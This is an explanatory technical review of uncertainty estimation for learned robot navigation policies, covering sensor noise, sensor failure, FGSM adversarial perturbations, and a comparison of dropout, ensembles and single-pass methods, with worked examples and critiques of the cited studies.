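# Policy uncertainty as a safety signal for learned robot navigation under sensor noise and adversarial attack

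## Learned navigation policies, corrupted sensors and the kinds of uncertainty

Robot navigation is the task of moving a robot to a goal without hitting anything. In the classical approach, one program builds a map from the sensor readings and locates the robot on it, another plans a path, and a controller turns the path into wheel speeds. A learned navigation policy replaces much of that chain with a single function, usually a neural network, that converts the current readings directly into a motion command. Engineers mostly train such policies in simulation, using deep reinforcement learning. The simulated robot tries actions, a scoring rule rates the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions with good results more likely.

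A trained navigation network outputs a speed and a turn for any input of the right size, even a scan full of static, a black camera frame or data from a building unlike any in its training. Nothing in the output shows whether the command is reliable. Work on policy uncertainty tries to give each command a score that rises when the command deserves less trust, so that the robot can slow down, stop or hand over to another controller. However, several different quantities are called "uncertainty", and some of them do not measure what a safety engineer needs.

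### The robot, its reward and its two networks

In *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017) trained a policy for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot for indoor use. They trained the policy in simulated rooms and then ran it in a real office. At every step the network receives fourteen numbers: ten laser-scanner distances spread over the half-circle in front of the robot, the forward and turning speeds of the last command, and the distance and angle to the target. Three layers of 512 units turn these into a forward speed between 0 and 0.5 m/s and a turning rate between −1 and 1 radian per second (a radian is about 57 degrees). The robot never reverses, because the scanner does not cover the area behind it.

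Later policies differ in their inputs and actions. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, use 1,200 laser rays and a robot that can also slide sideways. Bockrath, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy navigation with variational policy in deep reinforcement learning*, use a simulated TurtleBot3 that chooses among three actions (forward, left and right). They describe its input in one place as depth images from a camera and in another as a full-circle laser scan with the robot's pose (its position and heading). This discrepancy matters for identifying exactly what their noise corrupted.

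Researchers call the input an observation and use "state" for the full situation, most of which the robot cannot measure. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formal model, the partially observable Markov decision process. The next state depends on the current state, the action and some randomness, and the robot receives only an observation whose probability depends on the state. For example, the robot observes a pedestrian's position but not the pedestrian's destination, which is also part of the state.

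The scoring rule is the reward. In Fan, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty*, the robot earns 20 for arriving within 0.1 m of the goal, loses 20 for a collision, and otherwise earns 2.5 times the metres of progress it made in the step. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) keeps the same shape with 10 and −10. Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a run with later rewards discounted:

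$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ is just below 1; Jestel and colleagues use 0.99. Under the rule of Fan and colleagues, a robot that starts 2 m from its goal and covers 0.1 m per step earns 0.25 for each of the first nineteen steps and 20 for the twentieth, for a discounted return of about 20.9. If the robot hits a chair leg on the tenth step, the return is about −16.1. The reward has no term for uncertainty, so a policy that guesses correctly gets the same return as one that had good grounds for the same actions.

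Two networks usually share the training. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the return the robot can expect from where it is, and the algorithm uses that estimate to judge the actor's choices. In the version of Bockrath and colleagues the judgement is the temporal difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where V is the critic's estimate and s the input at each step. Suppose the critic gives 15 before a left turn and 12 after it, and the turn itself earned 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 + 0.99 × 12 − 15, or −2.87. The turn left the robot worse off than the critic had predicted, and the algorithm makes it less probable in that situation. Once training ends, the actor drives alone.

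Bockrath and colleagues call their baseline policy "deterministic" because each of its weights is one fixed number. Such a policy can still output a probability distribution over actions, and many do. This causes confusion, which the discussion of exploration below clears up.

### Noise, failure and unfamiliar scenes

Range sensors return slightly different distances each time, even when nothing moves. *DCLP++* (2026), a method for learning navigation from simulated laser scans, models this random noise as a uniform error of up to 1 cm plus a Gaussian (bell-curve) error with a standard deviation of 1% of the true range. For a wall 5 m away, the typical error is 5 cm. Bockrath and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to inputs scaled between 0 and 1, with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 0.5. They describe these levels as realistic, but the highest is half the full scale. Claims of robustness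 to sensor noise can therefore refer to very different amounts of noise.

A sensor can also fail without becoming noisy. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, simulated this on a two-camera robot by setting the images from one or both cameras to zero from the start, from some seconds into the run, or on and off in a four-second cycle. With the laser scanner off, a policy built on EfficientNet, a standard image network, reached the goal in 84.2% of runs with both cameras and 36.0% with neither. It could still reach the goal without cameras because the robot received the goal's direction and a signal on contact. The black frames are steady, so a monitor that looked for jitter in the readings would miss the failure.

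In an unfamiliar scene, the sensors work correctly and their readings are accurate, but the readings are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to train the policy. When Mahzarnia and Jamshidi replaced the checkerboard surfaces of their arena with photorealistic textures, the EfficientNet policy's success fell to zero in 500 runs, with or without the laser scanner. Accurate images of the new textures did more harm than having no camera images, probably because training included randomly dropped camera input but not these textures. Each network was trained only once, so the exact gaps between networks deserve some caution, but the fall to zero is harder to attribute to chance.

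Unfamiliar geometry can be just as bad. Jestel and colleagues trained a policy on open layouts with scattered obstacles, where it succeeded in 99.5% of runs. In mazes, it succeeded in only 3.3% of runs and drove into walls in the other 96.7%. A policy with the same architecture that trained on mazes and three other kinds of map succeeded in 76.7% of maze runs.

Even low light and motion blur sharply degrade leading object-search systems, according to *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions or search for objects. A sensor can also mislead a robot when it is working properly. Chakraborty, Weerakoon and colleagues (2023) point out in *RE-MOVE* that a laser scan registers curtains, hanging clothes and tall thin grass as solid obstacles, although a robot could push through them.

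### Adversarial perturbation and the FGSM formula

Noise, failure and unfamiliar scenes have no purpose behind them. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the observation that an attacker chooses in order to make the policy act badly. The best-known recipe is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers:

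$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the clean input, θ is the network's weights, y is the reference answer, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from y. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each input value raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the same amount ε in that direction, ignoring the gradient's magnitude. On the TurtleBot, it would lengthen some of the ten distances and shorten the others, each by ε.

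Unlike a classifier, a policy has no correct label to serve as y, so the attacker must choose the loss. The attacker can set y to the command that the policy gives on the clean scan and push away from it, or set y to a bad command, such as a hard turn into the wall, and pull towards it. Pulling requires a minus sign in place of the plus, which is how *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes the method. The sign is easy to get wrong. Bockrath and colleagues print an attack that adds the gradient sign of the log-likelihood of the robot's action. Taken literally, that step makes the action more likely, when an attack should make it less likely. Their code may differ from the printed formula, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check the sign.

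To attack with the exact gradient, the attacker needs the policy's architecture and weights, the current observation, and a way to alter the values between the sensor and the network. These requirements are demanding, so *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) also considers attackers without the weights. One knows the training environment, the algorithm and its settings, and the architecture, but not the random starting weights. Another also does not know the algorithm or its settings. Either can train their own policy, compute the perturbation on it, and apply that perturbation to the target. This can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues report, different networks often make mistakes on the same perturbed input.

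Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why an adversarial change of size ε does more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose the unit reads 1,200 laser values with weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and ε is 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the changes shift the sum by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,200 = 1.2. Random errors of ±0.01 mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,200, or about 0.035. The attack's effect is therefore about 35 times as large as the noise's. With ten laser values the factor is only about three, so a dense scan provides more detail but also gives an attack a larger advantage over random noise.

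FGSM is a weak attack by design. It takes only one step because that takes little computation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that a variant with several smaller steps does better. A policy that withstands FGSM may therefore still fail against stronger attacks.

A network's own confidence does not reveal the attack either. One of the handwritten-digit classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked mislabelled 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

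### Splitting the variance

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty in an output. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training experience, and more data could reduce it. In the maze results of Jestel and colleagues, for example, the policy trained on open layouts lacked something that training on more kinds of map supplied. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the sensors or the world, such as a 5 cm jitter in the laser readings, and further training cannot remove it. Predictive uncertainty is the total of both.

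One network with fixed weights cannot separate them, since it gives one answer per observation. The usual remedy is to obtain several plausible sets of weights, for instance by training several networks separately, and to compare their answers to the same scan. Let the network with weights θ output a heading change with mean μ and variance σ². The law of total variance then splits the variance of the action a, given the observation x:

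$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sigma_\theta^2(x)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\left[\mu_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first term, the average of the variances, represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the variance of the means, represents epistemic uncertainty. To derive them, we start with the mean of a² under one network, which is σ² + μ². Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the average μ leaves the sum of the two terms. Flögel and colleagues estimate both terms from K outputs, dividing each sum by K.

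Suppose three networks steer the TurtleBot, and each predicts a heading with a variance of 0.0025 rad², or a standard deviation of 0.05 rad (about 3 degrees). On a clean scan their mean headings are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08 rad, a gentle turn to the left. On a corrupted scan they are 0.40, −0.30 and 0.10 rad.

| | Clean scan | Corrupted scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean headings (rad) | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.40, −0.30, 0.10 |
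| Average heading (rad) | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Epistemic variance | about 0.0003 | about 0.082 |
| Predictive variance | about 0.0028 | about 0.085 |

On the clean scan, the averages deviate from 0.10 by 0, 0.02 and −0.02. The squares sum to 0.0008, and dividing by three gives an epistemic variance of about 0.0003, so nearly all the variance is aleatoric. On the corrupted scan, the epistemic variance is roughly 300 times as large, and the total standard deviation rises from 3 degrees to about 17. The average heading, however, hardly changes. If one network's command steers left around a pillar and another's steers right, the average points roughly at the pillar. A robot that used only the average would miss the problem, which shows up only in the disagreement between the networks.

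The example is simpler than real data in one respect, because it holds the aleatoric term fixed. When a scan is unlike the training data, each network's estimate of σ² is also an extrapolation, and Flögel and colleagues acknowledge that the aleatoric estimate is reliable only where epistemic uncertainty is low. In their tests, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose together.

Sensor noise is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, but only for a policy that was trained with the noise and could learn how much it matters. Bockrath and colleagues train on clean input and add noise only in the test. Noisy scans are therefore unfamiliar to their policy, and we should expect the networks' outputs to disagree on them.

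### Why exploration variance will not do

Many actors already output a variance, which sets how widely the robot explores during training. The robot draws each command at random from a normal distribution centred on the actor's preferred command, so that it sometimes tries something new and the algorithm can find out whether it was better. The variance need not reflect how much training experience the policy has with scans like the current one, so it may not indicate the policy's uncertainty.

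The standard version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most common training algorithms, learns one distribution width per action and uses it for every observation. Jestel and colleagues train this way, so their policy trained in open layouts had exactly the same action variance in the mazes, where it almost always crashed, as in the open, where it almost never did. They also turn off the randomness during evaluation.

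Other designs let the variance depend on the observation, which is an improvement, but the variance still does not measure the policy's ignorance. Fan and colleagues use Soft Actor-Critic, which adds a bonus to the reward for randomness in the action, multiplied by a factor called the temperature. They start with a high temperature and lower it until it is negative, after which training favours a low variance. Two robots with identical experience could end up with different variances because their engineers chose different temperatures. Flögel and colleagues modify PPO so that its variance depends on the observation, then add a penalty that pulls the variance towards zero, more strongly as training goes on. The penalty was justified, since training could fail completely without it, but the variance they report as aleatoric uncertainty must partly reflect the penalty's weight.

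Chakraborty and colleagues give an objection that holds even if the training algorithm leaves the spread alone. At a junction where both corridors lead to the goal, a good policy may give each turn a probability of one half. The action is as unpredictable as it could be, yet the junction may be one that the policy met a thousand times in training. For policies that choose among separate actions they use entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, in place of variance:

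$$\text{epistemic} = H(\text{average distribution}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each distribution})$$

Suppose two networks each assign a probability of one half to left and one half to right. The average distribution has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does each network's own distribution, so the epistemic part is zero. If one network instead assigns all its probability to left and the other assigns all of it to right, the average distribution and its entropy are the same, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the whole 0.69 is epistemic. The averaged probabilities alone therefore don't distinguish a harmless fork from a serious disagreement between the networks.

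### Uncertainty about the action, the map and other people

A robot may also estimate the uncertainty in its position and map. These estimates come from other parts of the system and can change independently of uncertainty about the action. In a long, bare corridor where every metre looks the same, the position estimate may drift by several metres while the right command is still clearly to go straight ahead. In front of a type of obstacle that was absent from training, the position estimate may be accurate to the centimetre while three networks steer in three different directions. Bockrath and colleagues handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The policy network outputs the covariance of the action, while the uncertainty of position and map enters through the reward.

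The movements of people around the robot are another source of uncertainty. Fan and colleagues train a separate network to predict the next laser scan from recent ones, with an uncertainty for each beam. They then compute the policy's action variance from a weighted average of these uncertainties, in which nearby obstacles count up to twice as much as distant ones. A large action variance in their system therefore means that something close to the robot is moving unpredictably, whereas in an ensemble it could mean that the networks lack training data. Both quantities are called action variance and have the same units, but a threshold for one would be meaningless for the other.

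Flögel and colleagues object that such methods leave out the uncertainty in the decision itself, which they regard as the crucial part. Their measurements support this distinction, since a measure of uncertainty in the network's internal features rose as the robot approached a person, while the uncertainty of the action stayed low. Low action uncertainty does not mean the robot can ignore the pedestrian, because networks that agree on a command can all be wrong about where someone is about to step, particularly if they learned from the same simulated crowd.

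## Estimating uncertainty by sampling: dropout and ensembles

To split the variance of a command, we need several plausible sets of weights. Engineers usually get them from a deep ensemble or from Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at every pass so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same observation through the network many times with different units switched off, and treats each thinned network as another plausible set of weights.

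Flögel and colleagues found that dropout gave a more useful signal than ensembles for a robot moving among people. This differs from the usual view. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026), discussing robot mapping, states that view as ensembles often giving more accurate and better calibrated estimates, meaning that the stated uncertainty more closely matches the actual error, but requiring far more computation. To compare the two methods, Flögel and colleagues first had to change PPO.

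### A variance output for PPO

Standard PPO uses the same distribution width for every observation, so twenty dropout passes would return different means but identical variances. The epistemic term would still work, but the aleatoric term would be the same in an empty hall as in a crowd.

Flögel and colleagues added a linear layer that uses the observation to compute the logarithm of each command's standard deviation. This made training unstable in two ways. The variance could grow until the distribution was almost flat, so the robot drove at random and learned nothing. Late in training, an update could also suddenly raise the variance, causing poor actions that led to more bad updates until performance collapsed.

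They dealt with the flat distributions by clamping the variance output between −20 and 0.25. A variance cannot be negative, so the limits presumably apply to the logarithm, in which case the largest standard deviation is about 1.28. They searched a grid of values for the highest ceiling that neither caused a collapse nor distorted the normal distribution. Against late collapses they added the variance penalty mentioned earlier to PPO's usual loss:

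$$\mathcal{L}^{\sigma} = \frac{t}{T}\,\lambda_\sigma\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{2}\left\|\sigma_i^2-\sigma_{\text{tgt}}^2\right\|^2$$

Here t is the current training step, T the total number of steps, B the batch size (128), λ a weight of 0.3, and the target variance is zero. For a single observation, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is (t/T)λσ², so the loss acts mainly on large variances. Halfway through training, the derivative is 0.03 for a variance of 0.2 and 0.0015 for a variance of 0.01. Early in training, when t/T is small, the robot can still explore widely in difficult encounters.

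### Twenty passes through one network

The modified network has two parts. A feature extractor, built from a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, summarises the observations, and the actor turns the summary into a speed and a change of heading. Flögel and colleagues put dropout in both parts but kept it out of the critic, where it could destabilise the training targets. After training, they run each observation through the network K = 20 times. Pass k gives a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k² for each command, and the epistemic and aleatoric estimates are

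$$u^{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar{\mu})^2, \qquad u^{\text{al}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

These are the two terms of the variance split introduced earlier, and speed and heading each have their own pair. The ensemble version applies the same formulas to 20 networks trained from different starting weights in simulations with different random seeds. These networks also train with dropout, but it stays off when they estimate uncertainty.

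During training, dropout switches off 10% of the units in the affected layers, but for the uncertainty estimate the rate rises to 50%. We can see how much this matters from a single linear unit that adds up inputs x with weights w. Dropout with rate p removes each input with probability p and, in the usual implementation, divides the surviving ones by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the sum is then

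$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

Increasing p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the factor in front from 0.11 to 1, which makes the variance nine times as large even though the network has learned nothing new. The formula also has no term for the number of training examples. An observation that produces larger values inside the network gets a larger uncertainty estimate, even if training included thousands like it. A deep network is more complicated than this single unit, but the example shows why dropout variance has no natural scale.

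Flögel and colleagues also measure uncertainty in the feature extractor, before the network has chosen any command. For each feature d, they compute the variance V_d over the 20 passes and compare it with a reference value from the range that the feature covered in training:

$$u^{\text{feat}} = \sum_d \frac{V_d}{\sum_j V_j}\cdot\frac{V_d}{V_d^{\max}}, \qquad V_d^{\max}=\frac{(h_d^{\max}-h_d^{\min})^2}{12}$$

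The reference value is the variance of a uniform distribution over the feature's training range, so a feature that ranged from −0.6 to 0.6 has a reference value of 0.12. If its variance over the passes is 0.03, its ratio is 0.25. The paper calls the reference value an upper bound, but a feature that jumped between the two ends of its range would have three times that variance. The first factor gives the most weight to the features that vary most, so a few erratic ones can dominate the score. The measure covers total predictive uncertainty, without separating the epistemic and aleatoric parts.

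For the ensemble, they average the feature variances without the reference values, because getting those would have required training all 20 networks in parallel in the same environment. This makes the comparison of feature uncertainty unfair to the ensemble, because feature 5 in one network need not represent the same thing as feature 5 in another. The variance across networks can therefore be large even when they all represent the scene equally well.

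### Training with one human, testing with noise and crowds

All the policies in this comparison were trained in one simple simulated scene, in which the robot and a single human swap positions. The human starts at a random point on a circle of radius 7 m and follows a standard collision-avoidance model with some social behaviour added.

In the tests, Flögel and colleagues disturbed this scene in four ways. They added Gaussian noise to the observations, with standard deviations from 0 to 2. They disturbed the robot's actions by adding noise to the heading and randomly reducing the speed, as poor grip might. They made the human move up to eight times as fast, and they raised N, the number of humans plus the robot, from 2 to 7. They intended the observation and action disturbances to raise aleatoric uncertainty, and the faster and additional humans to raise epistemic uncertainty. The observations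 describe people's positions, velocities and sizes, so the noise disturbs a processed summary of the scene rather than raw laser distances.

Their sensitivity score is the relative increase in average uncertainty per unit of disturbance:

$$\frac{1}{u(0)}\cdot\frac{u(\sigma_{\max})-u(0)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

where u(0) is the uncertainty in the undisturbed scene. Each cell below gives the score for dropout, then for the ensemble.

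| Disturbance | Epistemic, heading | Aleatoric, heading | Epistemic, speed | Aleatoric, speed | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 2.00 / 0.18 | 0.57 / 0.28 | 4.08 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.19 | 1.84 / 0.11 |
| Action noise | 0.67 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.26 | 1.46 / 0.64 | 0.31 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
| Faster humans | 0.25 / 0 | 0.04 / 0 | 0.39 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0 | 0.20 / 0 |
| Added humans | 1.99 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.47 | 3.01 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.38 |

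A score of 2.00 for observation noise means that, at the highest noise level, the epistemic heading uncertainty was five times its undisturbed value. With the ensemble, it was only about 1.4 times that value. The scores of 2.00 for observation noise and 1.99 for added humans are not comparable, because the first is per unit of standard deviation and the second is per added human.

Dividing by the undisturbed value also lowers the score of a method whose uncertainty is already high in a clean scene. An estimate that rises from 0.01 to 0.05 at a noise level of 2 scores 2.00, whereas one that rises by the same amount from 0.10 scores 0.20. Flögel and colleagues report that the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was always high, so part of its low score may come from the division. A high starting value doesn't necessarily make a poor alarm, since an engineer could subtract it. How much the estimate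 fluctuates in ordinary scenes matters more, and the scores don't measure this.

### Does dropout separate the causes?

Flögel and colleagues conclude that dropout can distinguish the sources of uncertainty and that the ensemble cannot, but their table gives little support for this. If dropout did separate them, sensor noise would mainly raise the aleatoric estimate and added humans would mainly raise the epistemic one. Instead, sensor noise raised dropout's epistemic heading estimate 3.5 times as fast as its aleatoric one, while added humans raised it only 2.2 times as fast. The noisy sensor would therefore wrongly appear to be a more epistemic problem than the crowd if judged by this ratio.

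The ensemble's heading estimates come closer to the textbook pattern. The aleatoric estimate rose faster than the epistemic one under both kinds of noise, and the epistemic estimate rose faster when humans were added. Like dropout, however, the ensemble does not reliably separate the causes of uncertainty. The increases were small, faster humans had no measurable effect, and the speed estimates did not show the pattern.

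Their explanation is that every disturbed scene is also partly out-of-distribution. The policy trained with one human and no added noise, so a noisy observation is both random and unfamiliar, and the epistemic estimate should rise. This is plausible, but it means the experiment cannot show whether the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A better test would train the policy with noise and then vary the noise within the range used in training. The aleatoric estimate should then rise and fall with the noise, while the epistemic estimate stays low.

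The aleatoric formula has a further problem, which Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) had identified for a critic's predicted returns in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks predict the whole distribution of the return as a list of quantiles; the 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the value that 90% of returns stay below. When a network has seen little relevant data, errors in its quantiles inflate their spread, so using that spread as the aleatoric uncertainty counts ignorance as randomness. Clements and colleagues therefore average each quantile over the plausible networks, then take the variance across the averaged quantiles as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is each quantile's variance over the networks, averaged over the quantiles.

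If we apply this to normally distributed commands, averaging the quantiles first amounts to averaging the standard deviations and then squaring. Flögel's formula squares first and then averages, which gives a larger result:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2 = \bar{\sigma}^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\sigma_k)$$

Suppose three passes give standard deviations of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20 rad. Averaging these and then squaring gives a variance of 0.010, while averaging the variances gives 0.015. The extra 0.005 comes from disagreement between the passes about how random the action should be, which is a kind of ignorance. Both definitions are legitimate, and Flögel's terms do add up to the total variance. But this disagreement alone will tend to raise Flögel's aleatoric estimate in unfamiliar scenes.

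Clements and colleagues also showed how to estimate both parts from only two networks, A and B. The epistemic part is half the average squared difference between their quantiles, and the aleatoric part is the covariance between the two sets of quantiles. If A predicts quantiles of 2, 5 and 8 and B predicts 4, 5 and 6, the epistemic part is 1.33 and the aleatoric part is 2. Using network A alone would have given an aleatoric variance of 6. The covariance measures only the spread that both networks share, so errors the networks make independently cancel on average.

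They tested the correction on a small grid with a cliff. A path along the edge had a higher expected return than the safe path (4.8 against 4), but there was a 5% chance that wind would blow the agent off. Agents that avoided aleatoric uncertainty learned to take the safe path with either estimator. Those using the uncorrected estimator overestimated the randomness, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often while learning. The grid is tiny, but the comparison used 30 training runs and changed only the estimator.

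### Mutual information for separate actions

Flögel's formulas work only for continuous commands. For policies that choose among discrete actions, Chakraborty and colleagues use the mutual information between the action and the weights, which is the entropy difference introduced earlier. Their final formula reverses the subtraction, which would make every result zero or negative, so an implementation should use the paper's earlier decomposition.

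Their policies imitate demonstrations instead of learning from reward. In a simple grid world, the demonstrations follow shortest paths, and an ensemble of 500 decision trees supplies the action probabilities. A version with images uses a convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout. Obstacles appear only at test time. When the robot could see only its immediate surroundings and its distance to the goal, the dropout estimate jumped to between 10 and 50 times its usual value as an obstacle came close. The robot can use such a jump as a cue to ask a person for help.

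The same estimator was much less useful when the robot could see a map of the whole grid. Uncertainty was high from the start, even far from any obstacle, and dropped briefly when the robot got close to one. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that an obstacle anywhere on the map makes the whole input unfamiliar at every step. With a map that showed only nearby obstacles, the estimate was highest close to them, but occasional spikes elsewhere led to unnecessary requests for help. An epistemic estimate can therefore correctly identify an unfamiliar input and still be useless for deciding when to stop, because the unfamiliar part may be irrelevant to the next move.

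Mutual information also does not fully solve the earlier problem of the harmless fork. Some separately trained networks may learn to take one good corridor while others learn to take the other. The estimated epistemic uncertainty can then reach its maximum for two outcomes, even though every network chooses a good route.

### Why dropout won in one study and lost in another

Outside navigation, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, found that an ensemble clearly beat dropout. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and place an object, partly by trial and error and partly from 100 demonstrations, of which about half succeeded. At each update, the algorithm has to decide how strongly to imitate the demonstrated action. It estimates the values of the demonstrated action and of the policy's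 own action, with standard deviations σ_d and σ_π, and weights the imitation by the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{Q}_d-\bar{Q}_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_\pi^2}}\right)$$

Here Q̄ is the average estimated value and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Q̄ is higher by 1 for the demonstrated action than for the other action, p is about 0.76 when both standard deviations are 1 and almost 1 when both are 0.2.

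After one million steps, the arm succeeded in 83.2% of tests with an ensemble of ten critics and in 60.0% with dropout in two critics. An ensemble of two reached 77.6%, so the number of critics does not explain most of the gap. An older method that uses two critics and ignores uncertainty reached 60.8%, so the dropout estimates brought no benefit. These figures are averages over five training runs of one task.

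The dropout rate may account for part of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of 0.1, while Flögel's policy used 0.5 for its estimates, which gives nine times the variance in the linear unit. If the variance is too small, p moves towards 0 or 1, and the algorithm either copies a demonstration fully or ignores it. The older method also does this, which might explain why the two success rates are so close. Flögel and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the dropout rate used at test time. Their ensemble had no comparable setting to adjust.

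The ensembles also differed in their training data. Flögel's networks each gathered their own experience. Passing a pedestrian on the left may be as good as passing on the right, and if some networks learned to pass on the left and others on the right, they would disagree at every encounter, even in a clean scene. That would explain the ensemble's high starting uncertainty, though nobody seems to have checked. A single network with dropout would have learned only one of these habits. Zhu's critics all learned from the same batches of data and estimated a quantity with one correct value, so they would be expected to agree on familiar inputs. More networks would probably not have helped Flögel's ensemble, which already had 20. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no appreciable improvement beyond ten, and Zhu and colleagues also found little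 improvement beyond that number.

Most importantly, the studies measured different things. Flögel and colleagues measured how much the uncertainty of a trained actor's commands rose when they disturbed the scene. Zhu and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a critic's values during training and looked at how quickly the arm learned. They put dropout in the critic, the one place where Flögel's team deliberately left it out. Dropout could therefore work better for detecting disturbances with a finished navigation policy and still work worse for training an arm.

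Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) tested both methods more directly in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, the paper from which Flögel's team took its two formulas. They applied the formulas to the predicted values of actions in three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They then replaced the input with pure Gaussian noise and checked whether the epistemic estimate was higher than for normal inputs. Dropout and the ensemble both detected the noise poorly, while two methods that need only a single pass did very well. Pure noise should be easy to detect, so this is serious evidence against sampling, although the tasks are much simpler than navigation and the policies chose actions by their predicted values.

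Charpentier and colleagues also found that the epistemic estimates from dropout and ensembles rose or never settled during training, although by definition they should fall as the policy gains experience. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty was still useful, because policies that explored by following one randomly chosen dropout pass or ensemble network learned faster and performed better in disturbed environments than policies that sampled from the aleatoric distribution.

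### What the passes cost

With 20 samples, dropout and an ensemble need the same number of passes for each command, but dropout requires training and storing only one network, while the ensemble requires 20. *When to ASK* (2026), which studies agents that request advice from a language model, therefore describes dropout as a lightweight alternative to ensembles. Dropout loses this advantage if the original training did not include it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes this point about large pretrained robot models, which take camera images and instructions as input, and adds that keeping several copies of such a model also requires substantial computing resources.

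Zhu and colleagues report that four million steps took 20.3 hours with dropout and 2.6 hours with an ensemble of ten critics. But they used 1,000 dropout passes, so dropout took only about eight times as long for a hundred times as many passes. The comparison would have been quite different with 20 dropout passes.

Using fewer passes makes the estimate noisier. If the outputs are roughly normal, a variance estimated from K samples has a typical relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 32% for 20 passes and 71% for five. Flögel and colleagues smooth their noisy estimates over several steps, which delays the alarm slightly. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) runs 20 dropout passes on each of three networks, 60 in total, to estimate the uncertainty in where a walking robot's feet will land. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*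 (2026) uses only five passes, and only during training, where the uncertainty contributes to the reward. The finished policy drives with a single pass, so it needs no extra computation but gives no warning when it is uncertain.

*ELLIPSE* (2026), a method for predicting a robot's waypoints, rejects both dropout and ensembles because the delay from multiple passes is "prohibitive for real-time robotics". That claim is too broad, because a graphics processor can run the passes of a small laser-based policy in parallel. But 20 passes per command may well be too many for a large image network on a battery-powered robot.

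## Estimating uncertainty in a single pass: variational and evidential networks

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a variance from repeated passes, but for a single linear layer a formula gives it directly, as the earlier dropout example showed. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) applies such formulas layer by layer to carry a mean and a variance through the network in one pass, a technique called moment propagation. Statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the delta method, to work out how a measurement error affects a result computed from it.

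Bockrath and colleagues use moment propagation in Trust-Nav, a navigation policy whose weights are probability distributions. Evidential networks also need only one pass, but they keep fixed weights and output extra numbers that represent how much evidence supports the prediction. Both approaches avoid sampling, but they rely on approximations that change what the resulting variance measures.

### Weights as distributions

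Each weight in Trust-Nav's policy network has a mean and a variance. Before training, every weight has the same prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance c that the engineer chooses. Bayes' rule would combine this prior with the data, here the robot's observations and actions, to give the posterior, the distribution over weights given that data. The exact posterior of a large network is too hard to compute, so training approximates it with a Gaussian by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a method called variational inference.

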